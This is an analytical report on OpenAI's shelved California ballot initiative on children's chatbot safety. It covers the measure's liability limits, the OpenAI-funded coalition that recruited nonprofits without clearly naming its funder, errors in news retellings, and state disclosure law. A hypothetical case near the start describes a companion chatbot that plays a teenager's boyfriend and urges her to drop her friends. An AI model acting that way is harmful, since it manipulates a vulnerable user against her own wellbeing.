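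Some critics also read the Act as restricting the use of chat logs in court. The most likely basis for this reading is the Act's definition of "encrypted user content", which covers messages that the company cannot read "without notice to the user". The definition adds that nothing in the chapter requires a company to weaken its encryption to disclose such content. This clause limits only what the chapter itself requires. It doesn't stop a family from showing a court the messages on a child's phone or change the ordinary rules on handing over evidence. The worry had some basis, because a company that encrypted its chats might have cited the clause when resisting a demand for them, but it was much weaker than the objection about who could sue.

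### Could the legislature have strengthened it later?

Besides needing a two-thirds vote, any amendment had to be "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure". The Act's opening section referred to encouraging innovation, strengthening California's economy and supporting "economic progress". Critics feared that a company could challenge a stricter rule in court by arguing that the rule protected children but harmed the economy. The February letter predicted "extensive litigation" over the purposes clause.

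The Act then listed nine specific aims, from age assurance to audits, and none of them concerned the economy, so a judge could have treated the earlier remarks as background. In *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court said it would uphold an amendment to an initiative if any reasonable reading showed that it furthered the initiative's purposes, though it struck down the amendment in that case. A bill to make the audits stricter would probably have passed this test. A bill to ban companion chatbots for minors would have been more vulnerable, because the Act was based on the assumption that children would go on using them under supervision. Yet such a ban followed most directly from the view of Common Sense Media itself, which described these chatbots as unsafe for anyone under 18.

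### A family whose child is distressed but not physically injured

Suppose a 15-year-old in Fresno gives her real age when she signs up for a companion chatbot. She talks with it for four hours on each of 100 evenings. It plays her boyfriend, without being sexually explicit, and urges her to drop her friends. It never sends the reminder that SB 243 requires every three hours. She stops going to school and needs $15,000 of therapy, but she does not harm herself or threaten to.

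Under existing law, her family can sue over the missing reminders. SB 243 requires an "injury in fact," which need not be physical. If a court counts every missed reminder as a separate $1,000 violation, the family can claim $100,000 instead of its actual losses of $15,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 has drawn attention for this possibility of large damages. The family would have difficulty proving that the missing reminders caused her distress, when the more obvious cause is what the chatbot said to her. SB 243 has no rule against encouraging isolation, so the family would have to sue over that under general law such as negligence, where claims for distress alone are harder to win.

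The Act would have changed her position as follows.

| What went wrong | Existing law | Under the Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No three-hour reminders | Family can sue under SB 243 | Family can still sue under SB 243 |
| Chatbot promoted isolation from friends | No specific rule; family can try a negligence claim | New rule, which only the attorney general can enforce; family can still try a negligence claim |
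| Nobody alerted her parents | No duty to alert them | No duty, because she was at no risk of physical injury |

The Act would thus have taken no individual claim away from this family. It would have made the chatbot's most harmful conduct unlawful, but any penalty would have gone to the state, and the family could not have enforced the rule if the attorney general chose not to. Whether this "limits" the ability to sue depends on which law the Act is compared with. The family would have been no worse off than under SB 243, but much worse off than under a law that imposed the same duties and let families enforce them.

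### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI had an interest in the liability rules because it already faced lawsuits. The Act would not have ended them, because individual suits under other state laws could continue, but it would have benefited OpenAI in the future. It would have imposed a long list of new duties on the company without giving families a new right to sue over them. In suits under older laws, OpenAI could also have told juries that it followed the state's detailed rules for protecting children and passed a yearly audit. This would have helped its defense, though it would not have settled a case.

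The new duties would also have cost OpenAI fairly little, since it was already doing much of what they required. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) appeared on 20 January, 12 days after the Act's filing. It describes parental controls for memory, model training and quiet hours, along with alerts for signs of acute distress. The Act would have included the same controls, plus a block for under-13s. OpenAI's content restrictions for teenagers also cover viral challenges, unhealthy dieting and graphic violence, as the Act did, and they go further than the Act on romance by reducing all romantic role-play. The company would still have had to pay for audits, carry out yearly risk assessments and test its settings with children and parents.

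The overlap does not show that OpenAI wrote the Act. Common Sense Media said it wrote the Act, and the text states openly that companies should use "readily available tools". A child safety group might reasonably have started from what the largest chatbot company had shown to be possible. But a law based on one company's existing practice requires little change from that company and puts most of the burden on competitors that have done less. Children using those competitors' products would have gained the most from the Act.

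OpenAI stood to gain more from forestalling stricter rules than from any single clause in the Act. The two-thirds vote and the purposes test would have protected the Act from changes by later legislatures, and the Act had a conflict clause like the one in OpenAI's December text. If other states had copied the Act, as Lehane hoped, its limits would have applied there too. Legislators could still have passed separate laws on matters the Act did not cover. When Fairplay and Encode AI welcomed the end of the initiative, they promised to oppose any bill that copied it, which suggests they objected to its contents as well as to the ballot route.

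OpenAI itself named public trust as the benefit, and for a while it gained some. Bauer-Kahan, whose bill the company had lobbied against, said she was pleased to see it working with a leading child safety organisation, but added that the legislature's role was unchanged. OpenAI still cited its "leadership" on the Act in its August letter to Newsom. The two letters show that this trust was limited, since groups that had fought beside Common Sense Media in 2025 did not accept its endorsement as proof that the terms were good.

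### Did the Act favour Sam Altman's identity company?

After the Standard report, Gizmodo suggested that the Act's age assurance rules could serve Altman's own interests, because he "happens to head a company that provides age verification services". It did not name the company, but appears to mean Tools for Humanity, which develops the identity network World.

Altman does not run the company, which he founded with Alex Blania in 2019. Fortune (2025) names Blania as its chief executive. In 2025 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described Altman as its chair and co-founder. In that position, he could still have had a conflict of interest if the Act had steered business towards World.

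The Act concerns users' ages, but World's main product is designed to verify that they are human. A spherical device called the Orb scans a person's iris and creates a digital credential, World ID, which Fortune (2026) describes as a way "to tell man from machine". The credential does not by itself show whether its holder is 14 or 40. A company that already verifies identities could add an age check, and World has a growing reason to look for customers. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that it plans to charge apps that use World ID, although this new strategy focuses on deepfakes and AI agents.

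The Act would first have required an estimate of age, which software can make from a user's behaviour. It did not favour iris scans or any other form of identity check. OpenAI's own system would very probably have been enough. It estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when someone uses it and the age they gave. As the Act would have required, it applies the teenage restrictions when it predicts that a user is under 18 or when the prediction is uncertain.

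The Act would have created some demand for verification from adults whom the software misclassified as minors, because the company could then treat them as adults only if it had "actual knowledge" of their age. OpenAI already used Persona, an unrelated verification service that checks a live selfie or an identity document. Other chatbot companies could have chosen World, Persona or any rival, or relied on free signals from app stores. Any benefit to Altman through World would have been small and indirect, and Gizmodo offered no evidence that it influenced OpenAI's decision to back the Act.

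## What were the nonprofits told when the coalition recruited them?

OpenAI's consultants asked child safety groups for endorsements twice. In February 2026 they wanted support for the Act, and in March, after OpenAI had shelved the measure, they wanted support for a list of general principles. According to the Standard report, the consultants named OpenAI only in the small print of an attachment to the February mailing and left it out of the March emails.

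Zukas gives the fullest summary of those emails. Gizmodo and Wilkins also worked from Shugerman's article in the Standard, but describe only one round of outreach and leave out the attachment. The finer details below therefore depend on Zukas's reading of that article. All three agree that OpenAI paid for the coalition and that groups lent it their names without knowing this.

### A committee in January, a coalition in March

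Accounts differ on when the coalition began, mainly because it began twice. Zukas writes that three OpenAI lawyers formed the political committee on 8 January, the same day Hiltachk's firm filed the text of the Act. Wilkins calls the founders "lawyers working for OpenAI". Both descriptions could fit either the company's own staff or an outside firm. At that stage the committee had to run a petition and perhaps win an election, and the backing of children's groups would have helped with both.

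The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with a website and a list of members. By then its aim had changed, because OpenAI was trying to get the legislature to adopt the same framework. Gizmodo's description of a group formed to push the Act is accurate for the committee in January, but not for what the consultants were asking nonprofits to sign in March.

OpenAI's lawyers had formed the committee more than two months before its fourteen members appeared in public, but the nonprofits might reasonably have assumed that organisations like theirs had started the coalition.

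### The February emails

In the February emails, the consultants described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". They attached a flyer that named OpenAI in the small print of a legally required disclosure. Someone who read the email but didn't open the flyer would have thought Common Sense Media was behind the campaign.

The description was partly true. Common Sense Media called itself the author of the Act in its January announcement, so it could pass for a sponsor as Sacramento uses the word. But the committee's registered name included the words "sponsored by OpenAI". A nonprofit deciding whether to endorse the measure would have wanted to know that Common Sense Media had written it and that OpenAI was paying for it. The consultants prominently disclosed only the first fact, which was more reassuring.

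They had a reason to do so, because a child safety group would open an email about a Common Sense Media initiative more readily than one about an OpenAI initiative, especially while families were suing OpenAI over teenagers' deaths. Lehane had told KQED in January that Common Sense Media's credibility was part of its appeal as a partner.

In February, though, a recipient could easily have learned of OpenAI's involvement by searching the web for the Act. Axios had reported the company's role on 9 January, and the headline of the press release announcing the measure named both partners. By 4 February, eight advocates had also opposed it in the letter to legislators that Common Cause hosts. Groups that followed chatbot law closely already knew who was behind the Act. The email was more likely to mislead a group that worked on some other part of child safety and trusted Common Sense Media.

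Zukas does not give the exact dates of the February emails. They may all have gone out before 12 February, when Fairplay and Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision to drop the initiative. Any sent later would have sought support for a measure its main funder had stopped pursuing.

### The March emails and the principles

In March the committee's public affairs firms changed their request and asked groups, some of which had already received the February emails, to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety." They presented the effort as a community-led push for stronger protections. The emails themselves again did not mention OpenAI, and this time the small-print disclosure was missing too.

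This omission was more serious than the earlier one because the recipients had fewer clues. Unlike a ballot measure, a list of principles has no official text, named proponent or file at the attorney general's office. The coalition's name differed from the Act's by only one word, so a reader who remembered the January news might have made the connection, but someone who had missed it would have had no particular reason to look for a technology company behind the principles.

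The Standard described the principles as "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Wilkins thought them "eerily similar" to the proposal OpenAI had already backed, and The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure* also noted the resemblance. Both descriptions can be right, because few children's advocates had objected to the Act's broad aims, such as protecting children from manipulation or giving parents more control. They objected to its definitions, its limits on lawsuits and the difficulty of amending it, all of which a short statement of principles can leave out.

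An endorsement of vague principles can therefore help whoever turns them into a bill. For example, a parents' group might sign a principle that outside experts should audit chatbots for safety, without taking a position on whether the public may read the audits. If the coalition then supports a bill that keeps the audits confidential, as the Act largely would have, legislators will see the group's name among the supporters. A group that knew OpenAI was running the campaign could have asked to see the bill first, or made its support depend on the details. The retellings do not reproduce the principles in full. Wilkins writes that the earlier proposal would have protected AI companies from liability, but does not say whether the principles also covered liability.

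The consultants didn't give the groups the chance to decide for themselves whether the source of the funding mattered. A nonprofit that agreed with every principle might reasonably say that it lost nothing by signing, whoever was paying, and perhaps some of the members that stayed hold that view.

### The legislators named as collaborators

The emails also named the offices of certain Assembly members as collaborators. Those members told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill. One office did not know who belonged to the coalition.

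Zukas, who reports this, does not name the members. Their denial was also fairly narrow. It does not rule out that an office talked directly to OpenAI or Common Sense Media, which were both openly seeking a law, and that a consultant exaggerated the conversation into a collaboration with the coalition. Even if that happened, the emails gave recipients a false impression. A small nonprofit cannot easily investigate every group that asks for its endorsement and may take a legislator's involvement as a sign that someone else has checked.

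A consultant might defend leaving OpenAI's name out of a short email by saying the law did not require naming the funder. But calling legislators' offices partners was a positive claim, and it was wrong if, as the offices say, they knew of no partnership.

None of the retellings reports who wrote the emails or whether anyone at OpenAI approved them. The senders worked for public affairs firms the committee had hired. OpenAI is responsible for a campaign it set up and paid for, but that does not prove its executives decided to keep the company's name out of the emails.

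### The launch and the website

The coalition listed fourteen member organisations when it launched on 17 March. OpenAI's name did not appear on the coalition's homepage or on the page headed "Our Coalition", so Gizmodo's remark that OpenAI "isn't just one of the members" but the biggest funder could mislead readers into thinking the website listed it as a member.

At least one news outlet publicly connected OpenAI with the coalition. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a report by Scott Budman of NBC Bay Area, a local television station, that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition to bring together parents, teachers and community groups. The summary is undated, so the broadcast may have come before or after the Standard report. It also has the relationship backwards, as a viewer would have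 thought that a children's coalition already existed and that OpenAI had decided to help it.

According to The News International, several groups did not know of OpenAI's involvement until the public announcement. They could not have learned this from the website, which left the company out, but they could have learned it from a television report that named OpenAI or a call from a colleague who knew the history of the Act. Wilkins instead writes that the groups discovered the connection after they had joined together to challenge OpenAI's initiative. The two accounts may concern different groups.

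On the day of the launch, EPIC publicised the letter in which it and other child safety and civil society groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the Act completely. EPIC also called its side a "coalition". OpenAI was paying for the newly launched coalition, but little in that coalition's own materials would have helped someone reading about both that week distinguish it from the one opposing the company.

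### How the groups reacted

Two of the fourteen members resigned after learning that OpenAI was involved. A third told the Standard that it first learned of the connection from the newspaper's call. The retellings don't name the three groups or report whether the third later left.

The best-known reaction came from a nonprofit leader whom the Standard quoted anonymously. The leader spoke of "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but also said, "I don't want to say they're outright lying". That judgement fits the February emails well, because "Sponsored by Common Sense" was not a lie but gave recipients the wrong idea about who was in charge. The leader may have belonged to one of the three groups already mentioned, so this may not be a fourth case.

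Josh Golin of Fairplay was the only child safety advocate quoted by name in the retellings. He had known since at least 12 February that OpenAI was behind the Act, because that day Fairplay publicly welcomed the company's decision to drop it. His discovery when the coalition approached Fairplay must therefore have been OpenAI's part in the coalition. He declined to join. In The News International's version of his remarks, he wanted OpenAI "to get out of the way" and let advocates and parents pass the law they thought best.

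Golin's later statements make it clearer that he could accept OpenAI's support for somebody else's bill but objected to its writing the rules and then recruiting children's groups to support them. A week after the Standard report, OpenAI released proposals for protecting children from AI. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), Golin said the company was using "the same old playbook" as Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives, with half-measures meant to calm public anger. In May OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a federal bill that Fairplay wanted passed. Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI’s Endorsement of KOSA* (2026) was warmer, and Golin took the endorsement as evidence of the bill's momentum, though he still wanted legislators to listen to parents and advocates before technology companies.

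Golin had opposed OpenAI on this subject for months, so his refusal was predictable and is weak evidence of how the emails affected less committed readers. The two resignations are better evidence. Those groups had been willing to support the principles, and they left after learning who was paying. Nothing in the reports suggests that the principles changed before they left.

The Standard's findings cover only three of the coalition's fourteen members. The other eleven may have known about OpenAI from the start, found out later and not minded, or chosen not to talk to a reporter. Wilkins refers to surprised organisers at "several" nonprofits, which is probably fair. The reported cases don't support IBTimes UK's claim that "many" groups were unaware.

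### Errors in the retellings

Other outlets summarised the Standard report within a day or two, and some of their mistakes have lasted. The most common is describing the Act as legislation. It was a ballot initiative, and OpenAI had stopped pursuing it about seven weeks before the Standard published its report, but Gizmodo called it "a piece of California legislation" and IBTimes UK wrote that it "continues to move through the legislative process". Legislators were considering chatbot bills that spring, including SB 1119, and OpenAI was trying to influence what they passed. But the coalition's members had endorsed principles, which did not commit them to any of these bills.

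Wilkins suggested that OpenAI was using the coalition to appeal to "federal regulators" and head off tougher state laws. As evidence of OpenAI's political ambitions, the article cites the company's lobbying spending, which rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025. Those totals are not about the coalition. The coalition's emails sought support first for a California initiative and then for principles meant to influence the state's legislature, and none of the other accounts mentions a federal regulator.

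There was also confusion about OpenAI's funding. Da Costa's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Child Safety Coalition Pushing AI Age Laws* lists a $10 million payment to the coalition among its headline findings, but its subheading says OpenAI pledged "up to" that amount. State records show a $10 million contribution in support of the ballot measure. It is unknown how much of that money paid for the March emails, the website or the consultants. Zukas made a larger error by accusing OpenAI of spending "years and tens of millions of dollars" on rivals to stricter children's bills. The company's first initiative dated only from December 2025, and $10 million is the largest sum anyone has documented.

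In the same article, da Costa argued that OpenAI "offers the exact services" that the law would require, citing Persona's identity checks and OpenAI's age-prediction software. OpenAI uses both on its own customers, but that does not make it a seller of age checks.

The worst distortion was of the anonymous leader's words. A Times of India headline of 2 April had "upset parents" saying of OpenAI, "They are outright lying". The words came from the nonprofit leader, who had specifically declined to make that accusation. Da Costa quoted the leader more accurately but cut the sentence containing the qualification, and wrote that "nonprofit leaders", in the plural, felt deceived.

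### What OpenAI and its partners answered

OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment before publication, and IBTimes UK also reported that the company had not responded. The News International printed one line, which it attributed jointly to OpenAI and coalition members: "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation."

That line defends the law, but the nonprofits had complained about the emails. Even a campaign for an excellent law could have told them who was paying for it. The line also repeats a claim Common Sense Media made about the Act in January, which many advocates had already rejected. Still, the statement shows that some members were willing to support OpenAI after the story broke, so not everyone in the coalition felt tricked.

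The retellings include no explanation from the public affairs firms or from Common Sense Media, whose name the February emails had used to attract support. It is not known whether Common Sense Media had seen the emails or agreed to the wording. Later in the year, when the Assembly passed Buffy Wicks's chatbot bill, the group's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* thanked parents, advocates and researchers "who built these protections in the open". That line praised work on the bill and did not address the emails.

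OpenAI has been open about some of its other connections with children's groups. *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* mentions the OpenAI foundation's support for Common Sense Media's institute and the company's work with the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. Neither relationship involved paying for the coalition's endorsements, but OpenAI's openness about them makes it harder to argue that it had a general reason for keeping its name out of work on child safety.

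### What became of the coalition

OpenAI came closest to addressing the matter in its 1 June statement on political advocacy, where it rejected astroturfing and promised to make its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". The statement deals at some length with Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally supported, but it does not mention the coalition.

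Two of OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile with what had happened in California. OpenAI said it had made no donations to "political candidates or campaigns". If "campaigns" includes ballot measures, the $10 million contribution in the state's records contradicts this. The company may have meant only candidates' campaigns, as the word is commonly used in American politics. It also said that no "outside political group" spoke for it. Perhaps OpenAI did not consider the coalition an outside group, since its own lawyers had formed it. In that case, its promise to argue in its own name should have applied to the coalition, and the March emails had not met that standard.

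The coverage from early April mentions no changes to the coalition's website or disclosures, and no departures beyond the first two. If nobody else joined or left, twelve of the original fourteen members remained.

By late summer OpenAI was using its own name to seek a children's chatbot law. In a letter dated 28 August, it urged Newsom to sign SB 1119, which it said built on youth safety measures the company had "long supported".

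## Was OpenAI's role hidden, and did the law require disclosure?

Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI was "secretly" funding the coalition, and Slashdot's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements For AI Sneakily Backed By OpenAI* repeated the claim. The word fits how the consultants approached child safety groups, but not what OpenAI told the press and the state. It is less clear whether anyone broke the law. The February flyer seems to have complied, but the emails and the website are harder to judge, because California's strictest disclosure rules cover ballot measure campaigns, and by March the coalition was asking for support for general principles.

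### What was on the public record

OpenAI announced its support for the Act jointly with Common Sense Media on 9 January, and Axios, KQED and CalMatters reported it. Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* lists the two organisations as having filed the measure. Press coverage identified OpenAI's role more clearly than the filing did, because the cover letter from Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk does not name a client. After critics spoke out, LAist used "OpenAI-backed ballot measure" in a headline.

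Common Sense Media's announcement of the Act does not mention a committee or explain who would pay for the petition. Someone who read it in January learned that OpenAI supported the proposed law, and could have learned from press reports that the company had committed about $10 million. To learn that OpenAI was behind a "coalition" with the same name as the Act, she would probably have had to check state records.

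Those records were clear. California requires a limited liability company that sponsors a political committee to disclose its owners to the state, so that donors cannot use an obscure company to hide their identity. O'Leary signed the disclosure form for OpenAI on 22 January, before the first recruiting emails went out. It gives the committee's name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety", where the text seems to break off. It gives the committee's address as that of Hiltachk's law firm. The form also includes a figure of $61 billion, which appears to be the capital that OpenAI's parent company had put into the business, not campaign money.

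California lets a committee with several sponsors from one field name the field instead of each sponsor, so the missing end of this committee's name may have included a phrase such as "child safety organisations". If so, the state's register presented children's groups as joint sponsors, although the FPPC's donor list shows OpenAI as the only large contributor. A group can be a sponsor without giving money, for example by helping to decide how the committee spends its funds. Nobody has reported which groups, if any, the missing words referred to.

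The NBC Bay Area broadcast is weaker evidence of openness. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics summary of it gives no date, and neither does any other account. Judging by the summary, the broadcast seems to have covered the launch, so it probably aired on 17 March or later. If so, it came too late to inform groups that had already agreed to be listed at the launch.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly point out that a company trying to conceal its involvement would not have made a joint announcement or paid a registered committee in its own name. The announcement is the better evidence because OpenAI chose to make it. The company had little choice about paying in its own name. California requires committees to disclose the true source of money that a donor earmarks for a measure, so OpenAI could not lawfully have hidden its name by passing the money through another group.

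### How a public fact can still be withheld

Suppose the director of a small parents' group receives one of the March emails and has an hour to decide how to respond. She could find out who was funding the "coalition" in a few minutes from the state's database, but only if she knew it was a registered political committee. Charities don't usually work together through such committees.

The state keeps its register mainly for reporters, rival campaigns and officials, who know what to look for. It helps the director only if one of them publishes what they find before she signs. The Standard published its findings on 1 April, two weeks after the launch. But the consultants knew who was paying them when they wrote to her, and could easily have told her.

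An organisation lending its name to a political campaign should ask who is funding it, and some of the groups may regret not having asked. But their failure to ask does not explain why the emails left out who was funding the campaign, and the two resignations show that at least some recipients thought this information important.

Wilkins, by contrast, overstates how hidden OpenAI's role was by reporting that organisers had been given "no indication" of it. That may be true of those who received only the March emails. But by Zukas's description, anyone who opened the February flyer had an indication, even if it was easy to miss.

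### California's rules for ballot measure committees

California's Political Reform Act, which voters passed in 1974, governs campaign finance and lobbying. A group that raises $2,000 or more in a year to influence voters on a ballot measure becomes a committee and must register with the state. Its regular filings must name its donors and the firms it pays, so they should identify the public affairs firms that secondhand accounts of the Standard report don't name.

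A committee counts as sponsored if, among other tests, one organisation supplies at least 80 per cent of its contributions or sets its policy on spending. OpenAI met the first test if it supplied all the money. A sponsored committee must include its sponsor in its registered name, so the words "sponsored by OpenAI" were compulsory. The phrase "sponsored by Common Sense" in the February emails looks worse under this definition, because on the available evidence the sponsor was OpenAI.

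The FPPC's *Advertisement Disclosures* (2024), a chapter of its manual for ballot measure committees, sets out the rules on advertisements. An advertisement must name the committee that paid for it, followed by that committee's three largest contributors of $50,000 or more. These duties apply even before a measure qualifies for the ballot, so the Act's early end did not exempt the February materials.

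The FPPC's *Political Advertising Disclosures* (2025) requires the disclosure on a flyer to be in Arial, in at least 10-point type, inside a white box at the bottom of at least one page. The box must contain nothing else. The names of the top contributors go on separate lines, and a state ballot measure committee that has raised $1 million must add a line directing readers to the FPPC's website for details.

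The crucial term is "advertisement", which Justia's *Section 84501* (2024) defines as a "general or public communication" that a committee authorises and pays for in order to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. The statute exempts messages from an organisation to its own members and emails to people who have asked to receive them. LegalFina's *Section § 84501*, a plain-language guide, describes the exemption as covering "personal emails", which is looser than the statute's wording. A consultant's unsolicited email to a charity would not be exempt just because it greeted the director by name, though a letter written for one person might not count as general or public.

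The disclosure rules can apply to electronic messages. The FPPC regulation *§ 18450.1. Definitions. Advertisement Disclosure* expressly includes advertisements in electronic messages, in their attachments and on websites. The statute on electronic advertising, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, goes further by requiring the disclosures on "an email message or internet website paid for by a committee".

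On its own, that sentence would cover every email a committee pays for. The FPPC's guidance suggests a narrower reading, because it has a separate, lighter rule for mass emails that are not advertisements. If a committee sends more than 200 similar emails of this kind in a calendar month, each must include the words "Paid for by" and the committee's name. That rule would be pointless if every committee email already had to carry the full disclosure. The narrower reading is therefore probably right for emails, though this is an inference from the guidance. It is less certain for websites, which have no lighter rule.

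### The February flyer and the email that carried it

The flyer is the easiest case. It promoted a ballot measure, the committee's consultants sent it to outside organisations, and the regulation covers attachments. If it counted as an advertisement, it had to name the committee and therefore its sponsor, OpenAI. It also had to list OpenAI as a top funder if the company had already given at least $50,000. Zukas reports that the flyer named OpenAI in a legally required disclosure. It is not known whether the disclosure met the rules on type size and layout, but nothing in the accounts suggests that it didn't.

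The email's compliance is more doubtful than the flyer's. The email also asked for support for the Act, but OpenAI's name appeared only on the attachment. If the email was itself an advertisement, it should have carried its own disclosure, unless the FPPC treats an email and its attachment as a single communication.

The committee's best defence would be that the email was not "general or public". That defence is quite strong if a consultant wrote separately to a dozen people at organisations she knew, because such emails look more like business letters than a campaign mailing. It is weaker if she sent the same text to a long list of groups that had never heard from her. The statutory definition sets no number at which private letters become a public communication, and the accounts do not report how many emails she sent.

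### When a ballot campaign turns to the legislature

By the time of the March emails, OpenAI was seeking a law from legislators, so different parts of the Political Reform Act applied. A company that employs lobbyists must report every quarter what it pays them and which bills they work on. It must also report its other payments to influence legislation, including payments for grassroots lobbying, in which a campaign urges other people to contact legislators. An organisation that employs no lobbyists must file its own reports if it spends $5,000 or more on such efforts in a quarter.

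Lobbying reports for January to March are due by the end of April, so even if OpenAI or the committee reported the March outreach on time, the public might have learned of it only weeks after the groups had signed. It is also unclear how much of the outreach was reportable lobbying. Asking a nonprofit to telephone its senator clearly counts as grassroots lobbying. Asking it to endorse a list of principles is less direct, although the consultants' fees might still count as a payment to influence legislation if the purpose was to show the list to legislators. None of the coverage describes how OpenAI or the committee reported these costs.

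For someone deciding whether to endorse, the more important difference is that lobbying reports do not put a funder's name on the message. The advertising rules are meant to tell people who is paying for an appeal when they read it. A bill from the 2019–2020 session, reproduced by the legislative tracker LegiPlex, would have extended those rules to "an issue advocacy advertisement". The 2024 text of the code still covers only candidates and ballot measures, so that change had not become law. A company campaigning for a policy would therefore have to name itself on the materials only when the policy was going to voters.

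### The March emails

Whether the March emails could lawfully leave out OpenAI's name depends on how closely the emails were tied to the Act and how many the firms sent. Neither fact is public.

| How the March emails count in law | Required disclosure | Would OpenAI's name have to appear? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisements for the Act | Committee's name and top funders | Yes |
| Not advertisements, but more than 200 similar emails in the month | "Paid for by" and the committee's name | Yes, as part of the registered name |
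| Not advertisements, and 200 or fewer | None | No |

The first row could arguably apply. California's definition of a ballot measure includes initiatives that never qualify, and the Act was still legally pending. The state had cleared it for signatures in February, proponents normally have 180 days to collect them, and on 17 March EPIC and its allies were still asking OpenAI to withdraw it fully. Critics saw a resemblance between the coalition's principles and the Act, so an investigator could ask whether the principles were meant to build support for a measure that OpenAI might revive.

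The argument that the emails were not advertisements for the Act is stronger on the evidence made public so far. OpenAI had said a month earlier that it would not pursue the initiative, the emails contained no request to sign a petition or vote for anything, and the campaign was by then aimed at the legislature. The FPPC would probably need more evidence to treat the emails as advertisements for the Act, such as a line in them about the ballot or an internal plan to bring the measure back.

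The lighter rule also depends on how many emails were sent. The coalition had fourteen members at its launch, but a campaign usually asks many more groups than agree. Wilkins writes that it approached organisations "across the country" but gives no figure. A firm could have filled the list by writing to 40 well-chosen groups, in which case the rule would not have applied. It could also have written to 400, and if it sent that many similar emails in March, leaving out the committee's name would have broken the rule.

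The committee should be able to answer this. The FPPC requires it to keep a sample of each mass mailing, including emails, for four years, along with the date and the number sent. If the firms sent more than 200, the committee should have the record until March 2030.

Even the lighter rule would have told recipients who sponsored the committee, provided it used its full name. The FPPC's own sample disclosure uses a full name, including the words "sponsored by" and the name of a fictional organisation. The FPPC lets committees shorten their names in some online videos and images, but they must keep the part that identifies the sponsor unless every sponsor appears among the top funders. A committee could not comply by calling itself only the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition.

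### The website

The coalition's website went live more than a month after OpenAI had shelved the Act. If the law required a disclosure on the homepage or the list of members, neither page had a proper one, because a proper disclosure would have given the committee's name, which would have included OpenAI's.

Unlike the emails, a website is plainly a public communication, and no minimum number applies. It is less clear whether a site about general principles has to carry the disclosure. The statute covers a website "paid for by a committee", which favours requiring it. But that wording belongs to a set of rules about advertisements, and the disclosures it refers to are the ones that advertisements must carry. If the site urged visitors to support the Act, or had been written for the petition campaign and then reused, it was very probably an advertisement. If it only set out principles for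 legislators to consider, the committee could reasonably argue that it was not.

Of the March materials, the website is the most likely to have needed a disclosure. This conclusion is tentative because the reports describe only two of its pages, and a disclosure elsewhere on the site might have satisfied the rule or at least made any breach less serious.

### Complaints and penalties

Nobody has reported a complaint to the FPPC about the coalition, an inquiry by the agency, or a campaign disclosure bill prompted by the case. SB 1119 regulates chatbots, not campaigns about them. The lack of a reported case doesn't show that the committee complied, because the FPPC hasn't published a view either way and inquiries can begin without publicity. Anyone may file a sworn complaint, and the agency generally has five years from a violation to bring a case, which for the March emails means until March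 2031.

The penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. The FPPC can fine a committee up to $5,000 per violation. For an undisclosed advertisement about a ballot measure, the liability can reach three times what the advertisement cost. If the committee had paid $30,000 for a website that counted as such an advertisement, the maximum on that basis would be $90,000, less than 1 per cent of the $10 million OpenAI contributed. Emails cost very little to send, so the $5,000 fines would matter more for them, particularly if the agency counted each email as a separate violation.

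### What was lawful and what was candid

The emails could have been misleading without breaking any of these rules. The FPPC explains in its manual that the law "does not regulate the truth or accuracy of political communications", because the constitutional protection of political speech is so broad. The agency can therefore check whether a flyer carried the required disclosure box, but not whether "sponsored by Common Sense" gave a fair picture or whether certain legislators' offices were collaborating with the coalition, as claimed. California forbids lobbyists to deceive legislators about facts relevant to a bill, but that rule does not protect a nonprofit misled by a consultant.

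The March emails were less candid than the February email, but the February email may carry more legal risk because only it clearly promoted something Californians might vote on.

This also suggests an innocent explanation for why the small print disappeared. The campaign's lawyers may have required a disclosure on the flyer because it advertised a ballot measure, and the consultants stopped sending the flyer when OpenAI dropped the measure. The disclosure could have disappeared without anyone deciding in March to conceal the company. But if so, the recipients in February learned of OpenAI only because the law required it, and the consultants told the groups they approached in March nothing about the company once they believed the requirement no longer applied.

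## Was the coalition astroturfing, and does hidden funding matter?

Tom Lyon, the University of Michigan professor whom the Standard consulted, reviewed the coalition's website and said that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing", according to Zukas. Lyon helped develop the theory of astroturfing, and *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models how a company can sway a public official by secretly paying for someone else's lobbying. His opinion therefore deserves weight, but it concerned the website. Readers of the site could see that OpenAI's name was missing, but not who had written the principles or whether the listed groups believed in them.

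### What the word covers

The term "astroturfing" goes back to Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas. In 1985 he received a large number of letters opposing a tax increase on alcohol, and he supposedly remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. It is unclear from the story whether the alcohol lobby wrote the letters itself or persuaded real citizens to sign them. Scholars still disagree about how fake a campaign must be to count as astroturfing.

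*Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier et al., 2026) reviewed 41 papers on astroturfing and found no settled definition. Under most of the papers' definitions, the organisers must intend to make grassroots support look greater than it is. Some definitions emphasise invented groups or impostors, and others emphasise central coordination. A few also include a business that funds a genuine citizens' movement without disclosing the funding.

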